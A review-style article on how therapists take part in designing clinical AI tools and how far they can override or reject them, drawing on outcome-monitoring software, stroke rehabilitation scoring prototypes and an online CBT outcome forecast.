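# Human-in-the-loop and participatory design of clinical AI, and therapists' power to reject it

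## What therapists can reject, and at what stage

Clinical AI is software that uses statistical models, usually fitted to data from earlier patients, to help health workers assess, treat or monitor people. In psychotherapy and rehabilitation, it can score an exercise, predict whether a client will improve, suggest a treatment or draft a message. Some designers want clinicians to stay in charge of decisions, and they have two main approaches. In human-in-the-loop design, a person reviews, changes or approves the system's output before it takes effect. In participatory design, or codesign, the people who will use a system share in deciding what to build. This differs from consultation, in which the developer or employer asks for users' views but keeps every decision.

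Therapists (here, psychotherapists, counsellors and rehabilitation therapists such as physiotherapists) can be in the loop without having helped to design the system, or the reverse. A therapist who can dismiss a warning may have no say over whether the software issues warnings at all. Another may have helped to design the warnings but work for a clinic that forbids staff to ignore them.

### Decision support, explanations and the word "feature"

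Most of this software is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Until recently, few such systems for mental health were developed enough for anyone to study their use. For *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making*, Auf, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for studies published between January 2011 and September 2022, and accepted only systems mature enough to be demonstrated in a realistic setting. They kept 12 of 1,217 articles. One of the 12 dealt with psychotherapy for a range of problems, but it reported too little to answer two of the review's three questions. More recent work includes *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*, which describes a test of a machine-learning tool for therapists who deliver cognitive behavioural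 therapy online.

Clinicians have more control over a decision if they can see what the system's advice is based on. Auf and colleagues define explainability as a system's ability to give its users clear and understandable reasoning for an output. Explainability by default means the reasoning appears with every output, without the user having to ask. A therapist with a client waiting may never open a panel marked "why?". Showing the reasoning by default also lets therapists challenge measurements they might not have known the model uses.

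Software designers use "feature" to mean something the product does, such as showing an alert or suggesting a reply, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean an input to the model, such as a joint angle or a symptom score. The statement that clinicians "helped select the features" can therefore mean that they helped decide what the product does or which inputs the model uses. Authors use the word both ways, sometimes within one article. "Product feature" and "model input" are clearer terms.

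### Four kinds of refusal

The power to reject is the ability to refuse something and have the refusal take effect. Clinicians may want to refuse one output, a model input, a product feature or the whole tool. All four could apply to software that warns a therapist when a client is likely to get worse.

Such software exists. It builds on routine outcome monitoring, the practice of giving clients short questionnaires throughout treatment and showing the therapist the results. Historically one of the main benefits, according to *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, has been to identify patients at risk of treatment failure. At Trier University in Germany, psychologists developed a system called the Trier Treatment Navigator, and *Why do patients go off track?* sets out how it arrives at a warning. From session six to session thirty, the software recalculates a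 "failure boundary" for each client at every session. It searches an archive of 1,234 former outpatients for the client's nearest neighbours, the people who most resemble this client, and keeps only those whose treatment went well. It then fits a curve to their scores on a symptom questionnaire, the HSCL-11. In outline:

score = b₀ + b₁ · ln(session number) + b₂ · (total sessions) + b₃ · ln(session number) · (total sessions)

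The logarithm allows improvement to be fast at first and slower later, and the last term allows the pace to differ between short and long treatments. A client who falls on the wrong side of the boundary counts as "not on track", and the therapist receives a warning and material for adjusting the treatment. Since the neighbours all improved, a warning means that the client is doing worse than successful clients did at the same point. A therapist deciding whether to heed the warning would want to know that this is a weaker claim than "most clients like this one deteriorate".

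Suppose a clinic buys a tool of this type, and the maker has added missed appointments as a model input and an automatic message to the therapist's supervisor whenever a client crosses the boundary. In session nine, the software flags a client whose father died two weeks earlier.

A therapist who attributes a client's bad score to grief and sets the software's warning aside is making an override, the refusal of a single output. Nobody else has to act, provided the employer does not punish the therapist for it. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes the Trier system, which also lets therapists apply or overrule its recommendations. But an override covers only one client on one day, and the same warning may return when the software recalculates the next week.

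Overriding a correct warning can leave a client worse off. *Can Machine Learning Approaches Lead Toward Personalized Cognitive Training?* cites research suggesting that therapists often cannot tell which clients are progressing, though many believe they can. In the studies it reviews, feedback on progress improved outcomes, especially for clients who were not on track. Setting aside a correct output is called underreliance. Overreliance, or automation bias, means accepting a wrong output when the clinician's own judgment or the evidence would have revealed the error.

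How much an override harms patients depends partly on how strong the advice was. Lutz and colleagues report on a model that recommended either cognitive behavioural or psychodynamic therapy to patients in German public healthcare. The researchers tested it on 413 patients whose data had not been used to build it. Patients who happened to receive the recommended therapy did only 0.09 standard deviations better than the others, a difference that chance could explain. Among the half with the strongest recommendations, the difference was 0.33. These figures suggest that overruling a weak recommendation would have worsened patients' outcomes very little on average, and overruling a strong one somewhat more.

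The therapist notices that missed appointments are pushing several clients towards the boundary. Many of them work shifts and miss sessions for reasons unrelated to their therapy, so the therapist wants the model to stop using missed appointments as an input. An override cannot do this. Unless the developer has built a control that can, as researchers did in some prototypes for stroke rehabilitation, the developer has to remove the variable, refit the model and check that the warnings are still accurate. This moves the boundary for everyone, including the clients of colleagues who found missed appointments informative. Therapists may well disagree about an input, and somebody then has to decide whether the model should use it.

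The message to the supervisor is a product feature, so it can be removed without changing the model. Therapists could like the graph of a client's progress and still refuse the message because they think it turns a clinical aid into a way of checking up on staff. The developer would then have to make the message optional, and the clinic's management would have to switch it off. If therapists had raised the objection during design and the developer had accepted it, the feature would not have been built.

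Finally, the therapists may decide that they do not want the software at all. Any one of them can stop looking at the screen, but clients will still fill in questionnaires and the supervisor will still receive messages. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) defines "non-development" as an organisation's decision not to build a system and "abandonment" as its decision to stop building or using one. In the example too, the decision is the organisation's, and the therapists' refusal takes effect when management declines to buy the tool or cancels the contract. To force that decision, therapists need some leverage over their employer or, failing that, a law. Collective bargaining can provide leverage, and has made AI a subject of negotiation at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente.

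Organisations do drop AI systems, often late. Chappidi and Singh found 91 cases of abandonment across many sectors in a public database of AI incidents, and in 77 of them the system was already in use. Feedback from outside the organisation, including public backlash, expert criticism and press investigations, played a part in about half. An incident database mostly records systems that have reached the public, so it exaggerates how late the decision usually comes. The researchers therefore also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems, many of which had never been deployed. The usual reasons were technical difficulties, lack of resources and internal politics. The practitioners also described five systems that they thought should have been abandoned but that their organisations had continued.

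An attempt to reject a whole tool can also end in a smaller change. When Chappidi and Singh reviewed the database, they had to exclude cases in which a developer had withdrawn a system and brought it back, or had changed one part of it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest.

### Participatory design began as a dispute about power

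Participatory design originally aimed to give workers influence over whole systems. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved at its annual meeting to study computers from the workers' side, and the project that followed ran from 1971 to 1973. At one of the factories, according to Bødker and Kyng's *Participatory Design that Matters* (2018), a new production planning system would inevitably have led to more overtime, and its shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look up the state of production. These were objections to the system's purpose, and redesigning the screens would not have met them.

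The Norwegian project produced technology agreements, textbooks and training courses for union members. Similar projects followed in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975 to 1979) and Denmark (DUE, 1977 to 1980). The DEMOS researchers held that no design process could remove the conflict of interest between workers and employers, and they proposed a model for negotiating over the introduction of computers. A Norwegian act in force from 1977 called for employers to keep workers informed about planned systems, and it stressed participation in design. *Bringing Design to Software* describes a national codetermination agreement that set out unions' rights to take part in decisions about the design and deployment of workplace technology.

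*User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) repeats three reasons that researchers gave in 1977 for letting users take part: users know things that designers need to know; participants have realistic expectations and resist less; and members of an organisation have a right to share in decisions that affect their work. A company could accept the first two reasons without giving up any control. The Scandinavian projects adopted the third. Pelle Ehn, who took part in them, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the work rested on "a strong commitment to the idea of industrial democracy".

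In the 1980s the researchers turned from bargaining over employers' systems to designing alternatives. The UTOPIA project (1981 to 1984) brought together researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union to design newspaper software. Formal system descriptions proved too abstract for the graphical workers, so the group built mock-ups, using paper boxes to represent a mouse and a laser printer. The methods became famous, but the software never went into regular use because the company developing it ran short of money.

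The Florence project of 1984 to 1987 brought participatory design to healthcare, building systems around nurses' daily work and professional language. It got further than UTOPIA had, producing two prototypes and a pilot system that the hospital kept using after the project ended. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who had led the project, nonetheless judged that it could not claim to have supported workplace democracy, because it concentrated on one profession and on particular work situations. Their more general argument about cooperative design applies directly to clinical AI. They say the design must become a working system and the organisation must be willing to introduce the changes, or else participation is a pleasant experiment and the democracy is an illusion.

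Bødker and Kyng write that as trade unions weakened, participatory design gradually lost its political side but kept its tools and techniques. A developer today can run a codesign workshop with prototypes and sticky notes without ever discussing whether the staff want the system.

### What participants in AI projects get to decide

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI in healthcare, education, public services and other fields. They placed the papers on a four-step scale, according to whether developers consulted people, included them in deliberation about existing options, collaborated with them on new options, or let them own the process and its outcome.

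Most projects mainly consulted participants. All 80 let them shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, what it optimises or the threshold at which it acts. None let them rule out AI, although a project whose participants had rejected AI would be unlikely to appear as a paper on designing it. That selection effect explains the other figures less easily. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, and only 18 papers described working with the same participants more than once.

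Critics call participation tokenism, or pseudo-participation, when people formally take part but have little influence on the decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that late consultation often feels tokenistic because it limits what participants can still change about the basic design. Early consultation can have the same problem. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County in the United States, where the authorities sought feedback early. The "external stakeholders" they consulted included agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge, but objections to the premise of the system were no longer being considered when participation began. The case is not clinical, but a hospital could do the same by inviting therapists to comment on a tool it has already decided to buy.

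### How often clinicians take part in designing clinical AI

In their review *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (October 2026), Rambach, Gleim and colleagues searched four databases covering medicine, nursing, psychology and computing for studies in English or German from January 2012 to February 2026. They looked for primary research in which clinical staff took part in developing, piloting, introducing or evaluating an AI-based decision support system. After removing duplicates, they screened 4,318 records, read 64 studies in full and kept 37.

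Even 37 is a generous count, because Rambach and colleagues included studies in which staff were only consulted. They did this because so few authors described their work as participatory, and they acknowledge that several of the 37 would fail a strict definition. Eight used explicit terms such as codesign, cocreation or participatory design. More often, authors described user-centred or iterative design, and in several studies clinicians mainly took part in interviews, focus groups or usability tests.

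Physicians took part in nearly all the studies, nurses in many and therapists in five. Most of the therapists whose discipline the review identifies were physical, occupational, speech or respiratory therapists. Psychologists took part in one study, on a tool for Parkinson's disease, and psychiatrists in two others. The review lists no one as a psychotherapist or counsellor, so this literature contains almost nothing about how psychotherapists fare in codesign.

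Clinicians' influence roughly followed the pattern that Delgado and colleagues had found across AI generally, but with somewhat more access to the model's data. In about twelve of the 37 studies, developers and clinicians jointly ranked "features", apparently meaning product features. In six, clinicians helped identify variables for training the model. Rambach and colleagues conclude that participation extended to variable selection, data labelling and explanations, while developers mostly determined the model and the algorithm themselves.

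Taking part in ranking features does not give clinicians the power to reject them. A developer can ask clinicians to rank ten functions and then build all ten, or build the lowest-ranked one because a customer wants it. Whether clinicians could reject a feature depends on who made the final decision, which researchers rarely reported. Rambach and colleagues had planned to grade the degree of participation in each project, but dropped the item because the publications either did not report it or left too much to interpretation. The publications also often lacked details of power relations within the projects. One of the exceptions was a team that held separate walkthroughs for physicians and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy on what people said.

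A publication may not report all of the clinicians' participation. A paper on a new model may give one sentence to workshops that went on for a year, and a developer may have dropped a function at the clinicians' insistence without anyone writing it down. Rambach and colleagues therefore recorded missing information as "not reported" and never as absent. Their figures describe what researchers chose to publish, so the true extent of participation may be greater.

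The review covers less of what happens once a system is in use, because none of the 37 studies provided systematic evidence about routine care. It cites two projects in which users could review or reject the system's suggestions. One was a decision support tool for treating depression, which its developers tested in a simulation centre. Users could reject the tool's individual suggestions.

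## Stroke rehabilitation software that therapists could correct

Min Hun Lee, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, worked with colleagues there and in Portugal on prototype software that scores the arm exercises of people recovering from a stroke. It lets therapists remove inputs from its model, which is normally a job for the developer. Physiotherapists and occupational therapists (who help patients return to daily activities) took part in the design, making this one of the few projects in the review by Rambach and colleagues that involved therapists.

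### What the therapists asked for

For *Co-Design and Evaluation of an Intelligent Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2020), Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues first talked to nine therapists from five rehabilitation centres. The therapists said they examined a patient's movement in full only every two or three months, because a full examination takes a long time and progress is slow. Between these examinations, they judged movement by eye. They had no single standard of normal movement, so they compared the affected arm with the patient's other arm. Smoothness was especially hard to judge, and therapists defined it differently. Some had tried measuring equipment but gave it up because setting it up took too much of the session.

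The therapists wanted measurements and a second opinion quickly. Three of them recommended the exercises and helped decide what the software should score. Two reviewed the screens and could not understand the names of the model inputs, so the researchers went through the names with them. "Normalized trajectory distance of spine x" became "leaning trunk to the side". The therapists preferred this to the clinical term, "lateral spine flexion", because they wanted to discuss the results with patients.

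### From a raised cup to a score

In one of the three exercises, the patient lifts a hand to the mouth as if drinking from a cup. A Microsoft Kinect motion-sensing camera 2.5 metres away records the positions of the patient's joints 30 times a second. Fifteen stroke patients did ten repetitions of each exercise with each arm, and eleven healthy people provided further examples.

Therapists score range of motion, smoothness and compensation, each from 0 to 2. For range of motion, 0 means little or no movement, 1 means the hand gets less than halfway to the mouth, and 2 means it reaches the mouth. Smoothness concerns tremor and coordination. Compensation means using other joints to lift the hand, for instance by raising the shoulder or leaning back.

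The software uses the joint positions to calculate quantities relevant to each score. For range of motion, these include the angle of the elbow and the distance from wrist to head. For smoothness, they are speed and acceleration, and for compensation, they are the tilt of the spine and the height of the shoulder. The model's inputs are the maximum, minimum, range, average and standard deviation of each quantity over the whole repetition.

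A neural network chooses which inputs to use for each patient's motion. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. At each step, the network either takes another input, at a penalty of 0.01, or assesses the motion, at a penalty of 1 if the assessment is wrong and none if it is right. Another input therefore reduces the expected penalty only if it lowers the chance of a wrong assessment by more than one percentage point. The network can use different inputs for a patient who compensates by rotating the trunk than for one who leans backward.

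The therapist sees the video, the predicted scores and a chart that compares the patient's two arms on the three most informative inputs. The 2020 version also had still images and graphs of joint movement, but therapists could not change anything. One therapist noticed that the software had failed to detect a patient's compensatory movement and that "leaning trunk to the side" was not among the inputs on the screen, and asked whether the system could be updated to include it. Another suggested letting therapists include or exclude inputs themselves.

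The group had already published an early version. *Interactive hybrid approach to combine machine and human intelligence for personalized rehabilitation* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020) describes it as combining a data-driven model with experts' knowledge. The therapists' requests therefore supported a direction that the researchers had already chosen. *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021) presents the fuller version.

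### How a therapist changes the model

The 2021 system puts a set of if-then rules beside the neural network. Two therapists supplied the initial 15 rules in an interview. According to one of them, the range of motion in the cup exercise is correct if the wrist rises at least as high as the top of the spine. Each rule compares a model input, f, with a threshold, τ:

rule-based score = average of min(f / τ, 1) over all the rules

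The software combines this with the network's estimate of the probability that the motion is correct:

combined score = w · (network's score) + (1 − w) · (rule-based score)

The weight w is the network's accuracy divided by the sum of the network's and the rules' accuracies. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as false alarms or misses increase.

A therapist can add an input as a new rule, remove an input or change a threshold. The threshold can be a number the therapist chooses or the value from the patient's unaffected arm.

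Lee and colleagues give three inputs for one patient whose range of motion the software had judged incorrect. The highest position reached was 0.30 with the affected arm and 0.88 with the unaffected arm. Maximum elbow flexion was 1.00 and 0.95, respectively, and a measure of the elbow's distance from the head was 0.68 and 0.71. Suppose each input is a rule, with the unaffected arm's value as the threshold. The scores are 0.34, 1 and 0.96, and their average is 0.77, which is high for an arm that reached only about a third as high as the other. If the therapist knows that this patient can bend the elbow without lifting the hand and removes elbow flexion, the average falls to 0.65. Removing the elbow's distance from the head as well lowers it to 0.34.

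Removing elbow flexion affects only the rules. The neural network can still use it, and if no rule contained it, the removal changes nothing. Based on the average accuracy figures, the network would have supplied about 58% of the combined score before the therapists' corrections and about 52% afterwards, so a therapist who rejects an input removes it from roughly half of the calculation.

### Agreement between therapists, and accuracy before and after correction

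To test whether the 2020 version helped, Lee and colleagues had seven therapists score recorded videos, 15 in each of three conditions. Agreement among the therapists, again measured as an F1 score, was 0.66 with the video alone, 0.69 with the predicted scores added, and 0.71 with both the predictions and the analysis behind them. The gain from 0.66 to 0.71 was statistically significant, but the gain from 0.69 to 0.71 was not (p = 0.18), so the predictions alone might account for most of the benefit. Therapists reported less effort with the full system and were more willing to use it.

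Agreement can improve without the assessments getting better, because seven people who see the same suggestion will tend to converge on it whether or not it is right.

The study also had no independent standard for correct scores. Two therapists scored all the patients' videos, and the researchers used one therapist's scores as the correct answers. The two agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their agreement as an F1 score ranged from 0.73 on an exercise with a cane to 0.81 on one that imitated switching on a light. The neural network's agreement with the reference therapist averaged 0.81, slightly higher than the other therapist's 0.76, though the difference could be due to chance.

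In the 2021 study five therapists corrected the system. Each worked on three of the 15 patients, with instructions to make the predictions as accurate as possible in a 30-minute session. Lee and colleagues report these average F1 scores:

| Model | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists' rules alone | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Rules and neural network combined | 0.83 | 0.91 |

(The abstract gives the starting point of the combined model as 0.8377. That figure matches a different neural network, which used every input.)

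The therapists rarely rejected the model's inputs. Per patient, they added 7.26 inputs on average, changed 1.06 thresholds and removed 0.33 inputs, which makes about 109 additions and five removals across all 15 patients. One likely reason is that the screen showed only three inputs for each score, so there was little to remove. The complaint that prompted the study was also about a missing input. The improvement in accuracy is therefore evidence about letting therapists add inputs that a model lacks, and provides little evidence about letting them reject inputs it uses.

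### Whether correcting inputs amounts to control

Therapists could change the basis of a patient's scores without waiting for the developer, which an override does not let them do. Each change applied only to that patient, so two therapists who disagreed about elbow flexion could each use their own approach with their own patients. But a therapist who found a general flaw would have to correct it separately for each patient.

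Therapists could choose only from inputs that the researchers had calculated from the camera data, so a therapist who thought pain had cut a movement short could not add pain as an input.

A more serious limit is that the system measured therapists' corrections against one reference therapist's scores. When a therapist considered adding an input, the screen forecast how it would change the model's performance, meaning its agreement with those scores. For example, it forecast that including the highest position reached would raise performance by 17%. A therapist with a different but defensible idea of compensation could therefore make a careful correction and read that it had made the model worse. Therapists were free to disagree with the software, but if their rules matched the reference scores less well, the system gave those rules less weight and the neural network more.

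There is a good argument for some check of this kind on therapists' corrections. The therapists' initial rules, before they were adapted to individual patients, did worse than every machine-learning model in the comparison. Clinicians can know how to judge a movement and still be unable to put that knowledge into rules. Some corrections will be mistakes, and a system that applied all of them could harm patients. But the check should depend on something better than one therapist's opinion, such as the agreed scores of several therapists or the patient's later recovery. Lee and colleagues call for studies with labels from more than one therapist.

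The gain from 0.83 to 0.91 is also hard to attribute to the therapists' expertise. Lee and colleagues did not compare the therapists' corrections with those of a program that added whichever input had the best forecast. They don't describe holding back any of a patient's repetitions to test the corrected model, so part of the gain may come from fitting the rules to the same motions used to measure it. The figures are also averages over 15 patients, so the corrections may have made the model worse for some of them.

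In a clinic, a new patient would have no reference scores, so somebody would have to score several repetitions by hand before the software could make forecasts or set its weights for that patient. The therapists had wanted the software partly because they were short of time. The group addressed the time and effort of scoring in 2022, in *Towards Efficient Annotations for a Human-AI Collaborative, Clinical Decision Support System* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues). The tests of the 2020 and 2021 versions used recorded exercises, and no patient's treatment depended on the result.

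### Do explanations help therapists notice a wrong score?

A therapist will correct a model only after noticing that something is wrong. The chart of important inputs might help, but it might also make a wrong score look well founded. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested adding counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to differ for the score to change. In one example, the software gives a patient 2 for range of motion. According to the explanation, the score would drop to 0 if the maximum shoulder abduction (how far the arm moves out from the body) fell to 0.65 and the range of elbow flexion to 0.19. The idea was that people tend to use a list of important inputs to confirm the score, and that a counterfactual would make them think about how it could have come out differently.

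Seven therapists and ten laypeople, all students, assessed videos of the cup exercise. Each participant assessed eight cases in a condition with the list of important inputs and eight in a condition with the list plus counterfactuals. They gave their own assessment before seeing the software's score, and could then revise their assessment. The researchers chose the cases so that five of the eight scores in each condition were wrong.

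Wrong scores misled both groups. With the list alone, the therapists' F1 score on these cases fell by 8.6 points (on a scale of 100) after they saw the software's output, and the laypeople's fell by 18.0. With counterfactuals, the falls were 2.8 and 14.0. Lee and Chew also counted how often participants followed or rejected the software. They give the differences as shares of all decisions, but it is more informative to separate the cases by whether the software was right:

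| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong score | 11 fewer, out of 35 cases | 28 fewer, out of 50 cases |
| Rejecting a right score | 6 more, out of 21 cases | 4 more, out of 30 cases |
| Right decisions in total | 5 more, out of 56 | 24 more, out of 80 |
| Average time per decision | 21 seconds longer | 17 seconds longer |

According to the abstract, counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the net fall in wrong decisions across both groups (29 out of 136), and most of it came from the laypeople.

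Counterfactuals made the therapists reject 31% more of the wrong scores, but also 29% more of the right ones. The therapists seem to have become more sceptical in general, without getting better at telling right scores from wrong ones. This helped in the experiment because most of the scores were wrong. If the same changes held for software that is right nine times in ten, then in 100 decisions the therapists would follow about three fewer wrong scores and reject about 26 more right ones. Six decisions by seven people are weak evidence for any forecast, and therapists would probably learn to trust a more accurate system. Still, the therapists' results do not show that counterfactuals would help in ordinary use. The laypeople did get better at telling right scores from wrong ones. They followed 56% fewer of the wrong scores and rejected only 13% more of the right ones.

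Participants rated their trust in the software at 74 out of 100 with the list and 45 with the counterfactuals. The software was right in 37.5% of cases, which is closer to the second rating, so Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals help people judge its accuracy. Another explanation is that people disliked the format. The list came with a chart and the counterfactuals came as text, which participants found more frustrating and less useful.

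In the experiment, agreement rose with the list alone even when the score was wrong, by 1.4 points among therapists and 8.0 among laypeople. Some of the rise in therapists' agreement when they used the software in the codesign study, from 0.66 to 0.71, could have come about in the same way.

Later research suggests that the effect of counterfactuals depends on their form. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give an interval. Only the intervals significantly changed how much people relied on the AI, increasing reliance compared with no explanation. Lee and Chew had compared counterfactuals with another explanation, so both results can be true, but designers cannot assume that adding counterfactuals will make people more cautious.

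### Work in 2025 and 2026

Lee's more recent work gives therapists a different kind of control by letting them decide which cases to hand over to the software (Lee and Tok, 2025, *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*). A therapist sets a confidence threshold, say 60%, sees how well the software did on earlier cases above it, and then decides which current cases need human review. This can save time, but therapists lose the chance to catch errors in the cases they delegate.

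The arrangement works only if the software's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Confidence is usually measured as the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, but Lee and Tok used distance instead. The neural network represents each motion as a point in a mathematical space, where motions with the same score tend to cluster. The software measures how far a new motion lies from the centre of each cluster and converts the distances into confidence scores. Therapists can inspect the nearest earlier cases on screen and see how far therapists had agreed about them.

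Nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 20 less experienced health workers and students tried the system. Those who saw the distance-based display had an 8.20% higher rate of correct decisions than those who saw ordinary confidence figures, and they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The display included the similar cases as well as the new measure, so either could explain the improvement. Trying out thresholds beforehand lowered overreliance by 3.58% with the ordinary figures and by 1.85% with the distance-based display, which are small effects in a group of 29.

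Lee's *Research Statement* (2025) lists stroke rehabilitation alongside newer projects on medical images and the detection of stroke symptoms. In *Exploring rehabilitation therapists' knowledge and perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, Clark, DelVecchio and colleagues (2025), including Lee, plan to use therapists' views to guide the development of new tools, which by itself is only consultation.

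*PhaseAware* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a human-in-the-loop method for scoring rehabilitation exercises, and *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) builds uncertainty estimates into decision support. In *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025), clinicians direct a language model that writes the software. A therapist who can do that could leave out an unwanted feature from the start instead of asking a developer to remove it.

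## Outcome predictions for supporters of online cognitive behavioural therapy

SilverCloud Health, an Irish company that provides online programmes of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for depression and anxiety, developed a forecasting tool with Microsoft Research and Trinity College Dublin. Practitioners used the tool with real clients, whereas the stroke software never affected a patient's treatment. *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health* (Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, 2022) describes the design work.

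### The service

Clients work through a SilverCloud programme of reading, videos, quizzes and exercises in their own time. Every week or two, a human supporter reviews the client's activity and sends a message or telephones. In the English National Health Service (NHS), the supporters are psychological wellbeing practitioners, typically psychology graduates with extra training in brief help for mild to moderate symptoms. They guide clients through the programme but are not psychotherapists. A written review takes 10 to 15 minutes, and many of the supporters in the study had 15 to 30 clients on the platform, or more.

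The supporter's screen shows which pages and exercises the client has used, any messages, and the client's scores on two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 measures depression from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 measures anxiety from 0 to 21. Supporters can unlock extra modules. If a client is not improving after several weeks, the supporter takes the case to a supervision meeting, which can lead to more intensive treatment.

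### How the team settled on a forecast

The researchers first interviewed 15 practitioners from one NHS organisation for an hour each, as reported in Thieme's *Understanding the Information Needs and Practices of Human Supporters* (2021). Most questions were about how supporters work, and the researchers derived possible uses of AI from the answers. AI might detect risks to a client early, explain why someone was not improving, or predict who would stop using the programme. It might also recommend modules, pick out important passages in clients' messages, write routine text or coach inexperienced supporters. Some of the supporters' own wishes were simpler, such as seeing how long clients spent on the material and knowing whether their messages to clients were helping.

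The team ruled out several of these ideas to protect clients' privacy. Before analysing the data, they removed everything clients had written, so no model could learn from clients' words. The researchers built a model that suggested which module a client should do next, but they did not develop it further. Supporters enjoyed unlocking modules because it gave them a sense of purpose, and the researchers thought an automatic choice might make them feel replaced. Such recommendations are also hard to check, because even experts often disagree about the best treatment for a particular person. The team also decided against standardising or automating messages, partly because some clients already doubted that their supporter was a real person. In each case the researchers anticipated the objection from what supporters had told them about their work.

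The idea of forecasting outcomes came from the team's clinical collaborators, who knew the research on giving therapists feedback about clients' progress. During the interviews, the researchers asked four of the 15 practitioners what they thought of it. Three saw some value in an earlier warning, though one of them also called it "a double-edged sword" and expected many colleagues to put less effort into a client with a poor forecast. The fourth rejected it, saying "I don't really believe in that". Thieme and colleagues went ahead with the idea, and say they chose it for its clinical value and because the available data could support it. They acknowledge that the interviews had suggested other and "perhaps more impactful" uses.

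### What the model predicts

The tool predicts "reliable improvement", a fall of at least six points on the PHQ-9 or four on the GAD-7 by the end of treatment. Measurement error alone is unlikely to produce changes that large. A client whose PHQ-9 score falls from 15 to 10 has improved but does not meet the definition.

Prasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*, describe how they built one model for depression and one for anxiety from the records of 45,876 clients. Both are recurrent neural networks, which read a series of values in order and keep a memory of the earlier ones. The researchers tried different model inputs, including counts of 1,133 kinds of activity on the platform:

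| Model inputs | Accuracy, depression | Accuracy, anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Total questionnaire scores | 83.8% | 78.9% |
| Activity on the platform | 71.2% | 60.9% |
| Both | 83.9% | 79.9% |

Activity added so little to the forecast that it was left out, so the forecast uses only questionnaire scores. Supporters had said they never interpret these scores in isolation, since a student's scores may rise because of exams.

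Predictions become more accurate as clients complete more questionnaires. After three sets, accuracy is about 88% for depression and 87% for anxiety. For depression, always predicting no reliable improvement would have been right about 74% of the time, because only about 26% of clients improved reliably on that measure.

The errors are also lopsided, by design. A client who wrongly gets a good forecast may miss out on extra help, so the team set the model to make that mistake with only 5% of those who will not improve. In exchange, it misses about a third of those who will. For depression, this works out roughly as follows for 100 clients:

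| | Good forecast | Poor forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Client improves reliably | 17 | 9 |
| Client does not | 4 | 70 |

Clinicians influenced this setting. They said they would work harder on most cases with a poor forecast, whether or not the forecast was right, so the team concluded that wrongly pessimistic forecasts would do less harm than wrongly optimistic ones. Few of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave participants that kind of influence.

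The model misses future improvement more often in people with worse symptoms. At the same setting, it identified only about half of the clients with moderate or severe depression who went on to improve. Prasad and colleagues also estimate that almost 60% of clients would never receive a forecast, because they leave, finish or change treatment before completing three sets of questionnaires.

### What practitioners changed on the screen

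After the models were built, researchers and SilverCloud's designers spent six weeks preparing five mock-ups. They showed the mock-ups in individual video sessions to 13 practitioners, seven of whom had taken part in the interviews. The researchers asked when, where and how a prediction would be useful, "if at all", and which display worked best.

| Mock-up | Practitioners' reactions | Result |
|---|---|---|
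| Dial with a green "yes" and a red "no" | Quick to read, but to one person it "screams failure" | Dropped, though percentages stayed in a menu |
| Table of several outcomes, in words | Too wordy, with vague labels | Dropped |
| Small bar with an arrow and a label | Clear and neutral; the favourite | Basis of the final design |
| Comparison with similar clients | Too complicated, and likely to encourage competition between supporters | Dropped |
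| Forecasts for all of a supporter's clients on one page | Useful to some supervisors, demoralising to others | Dropped |

The final design shows the prediction as a row of five boxes, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", in shades from grey to green. Supporters can open a general explanation with an information button. Practitioners preferred this to having explanations shown by default because they had no time to read more. The client's past scores appear on the same page, so a supporter can see the data behind the prediction but not how the model weighs them.

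### Workload, staff monitoring and responsibility

Practitioners worried that wrong forecasts would lead them to offer unnecessary sessions, adding to their caseloads and burnout. They also expected busy colleagues to rely on the forecast as a shortcut. One practitioner said they would trust the forecast over their own intuition unless they had a very good reason not to. Another feared that supporters would rush clients with good forecasts through treatment.

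The forecasts could also be used to monitor supporters. NHS services measure their own success by reliable improvement, so a forecast about a client is also a forecast of the supporter's results. Some team leaders liked this because they could help a struggling supporter earlier. Several supporters thought that a run of poor forecasts would make them doubt their competence. Dropping the comparison and the overview page made it harder to rank staff by their clients' forecasts, but it did not forbid managers to judge staff that way.

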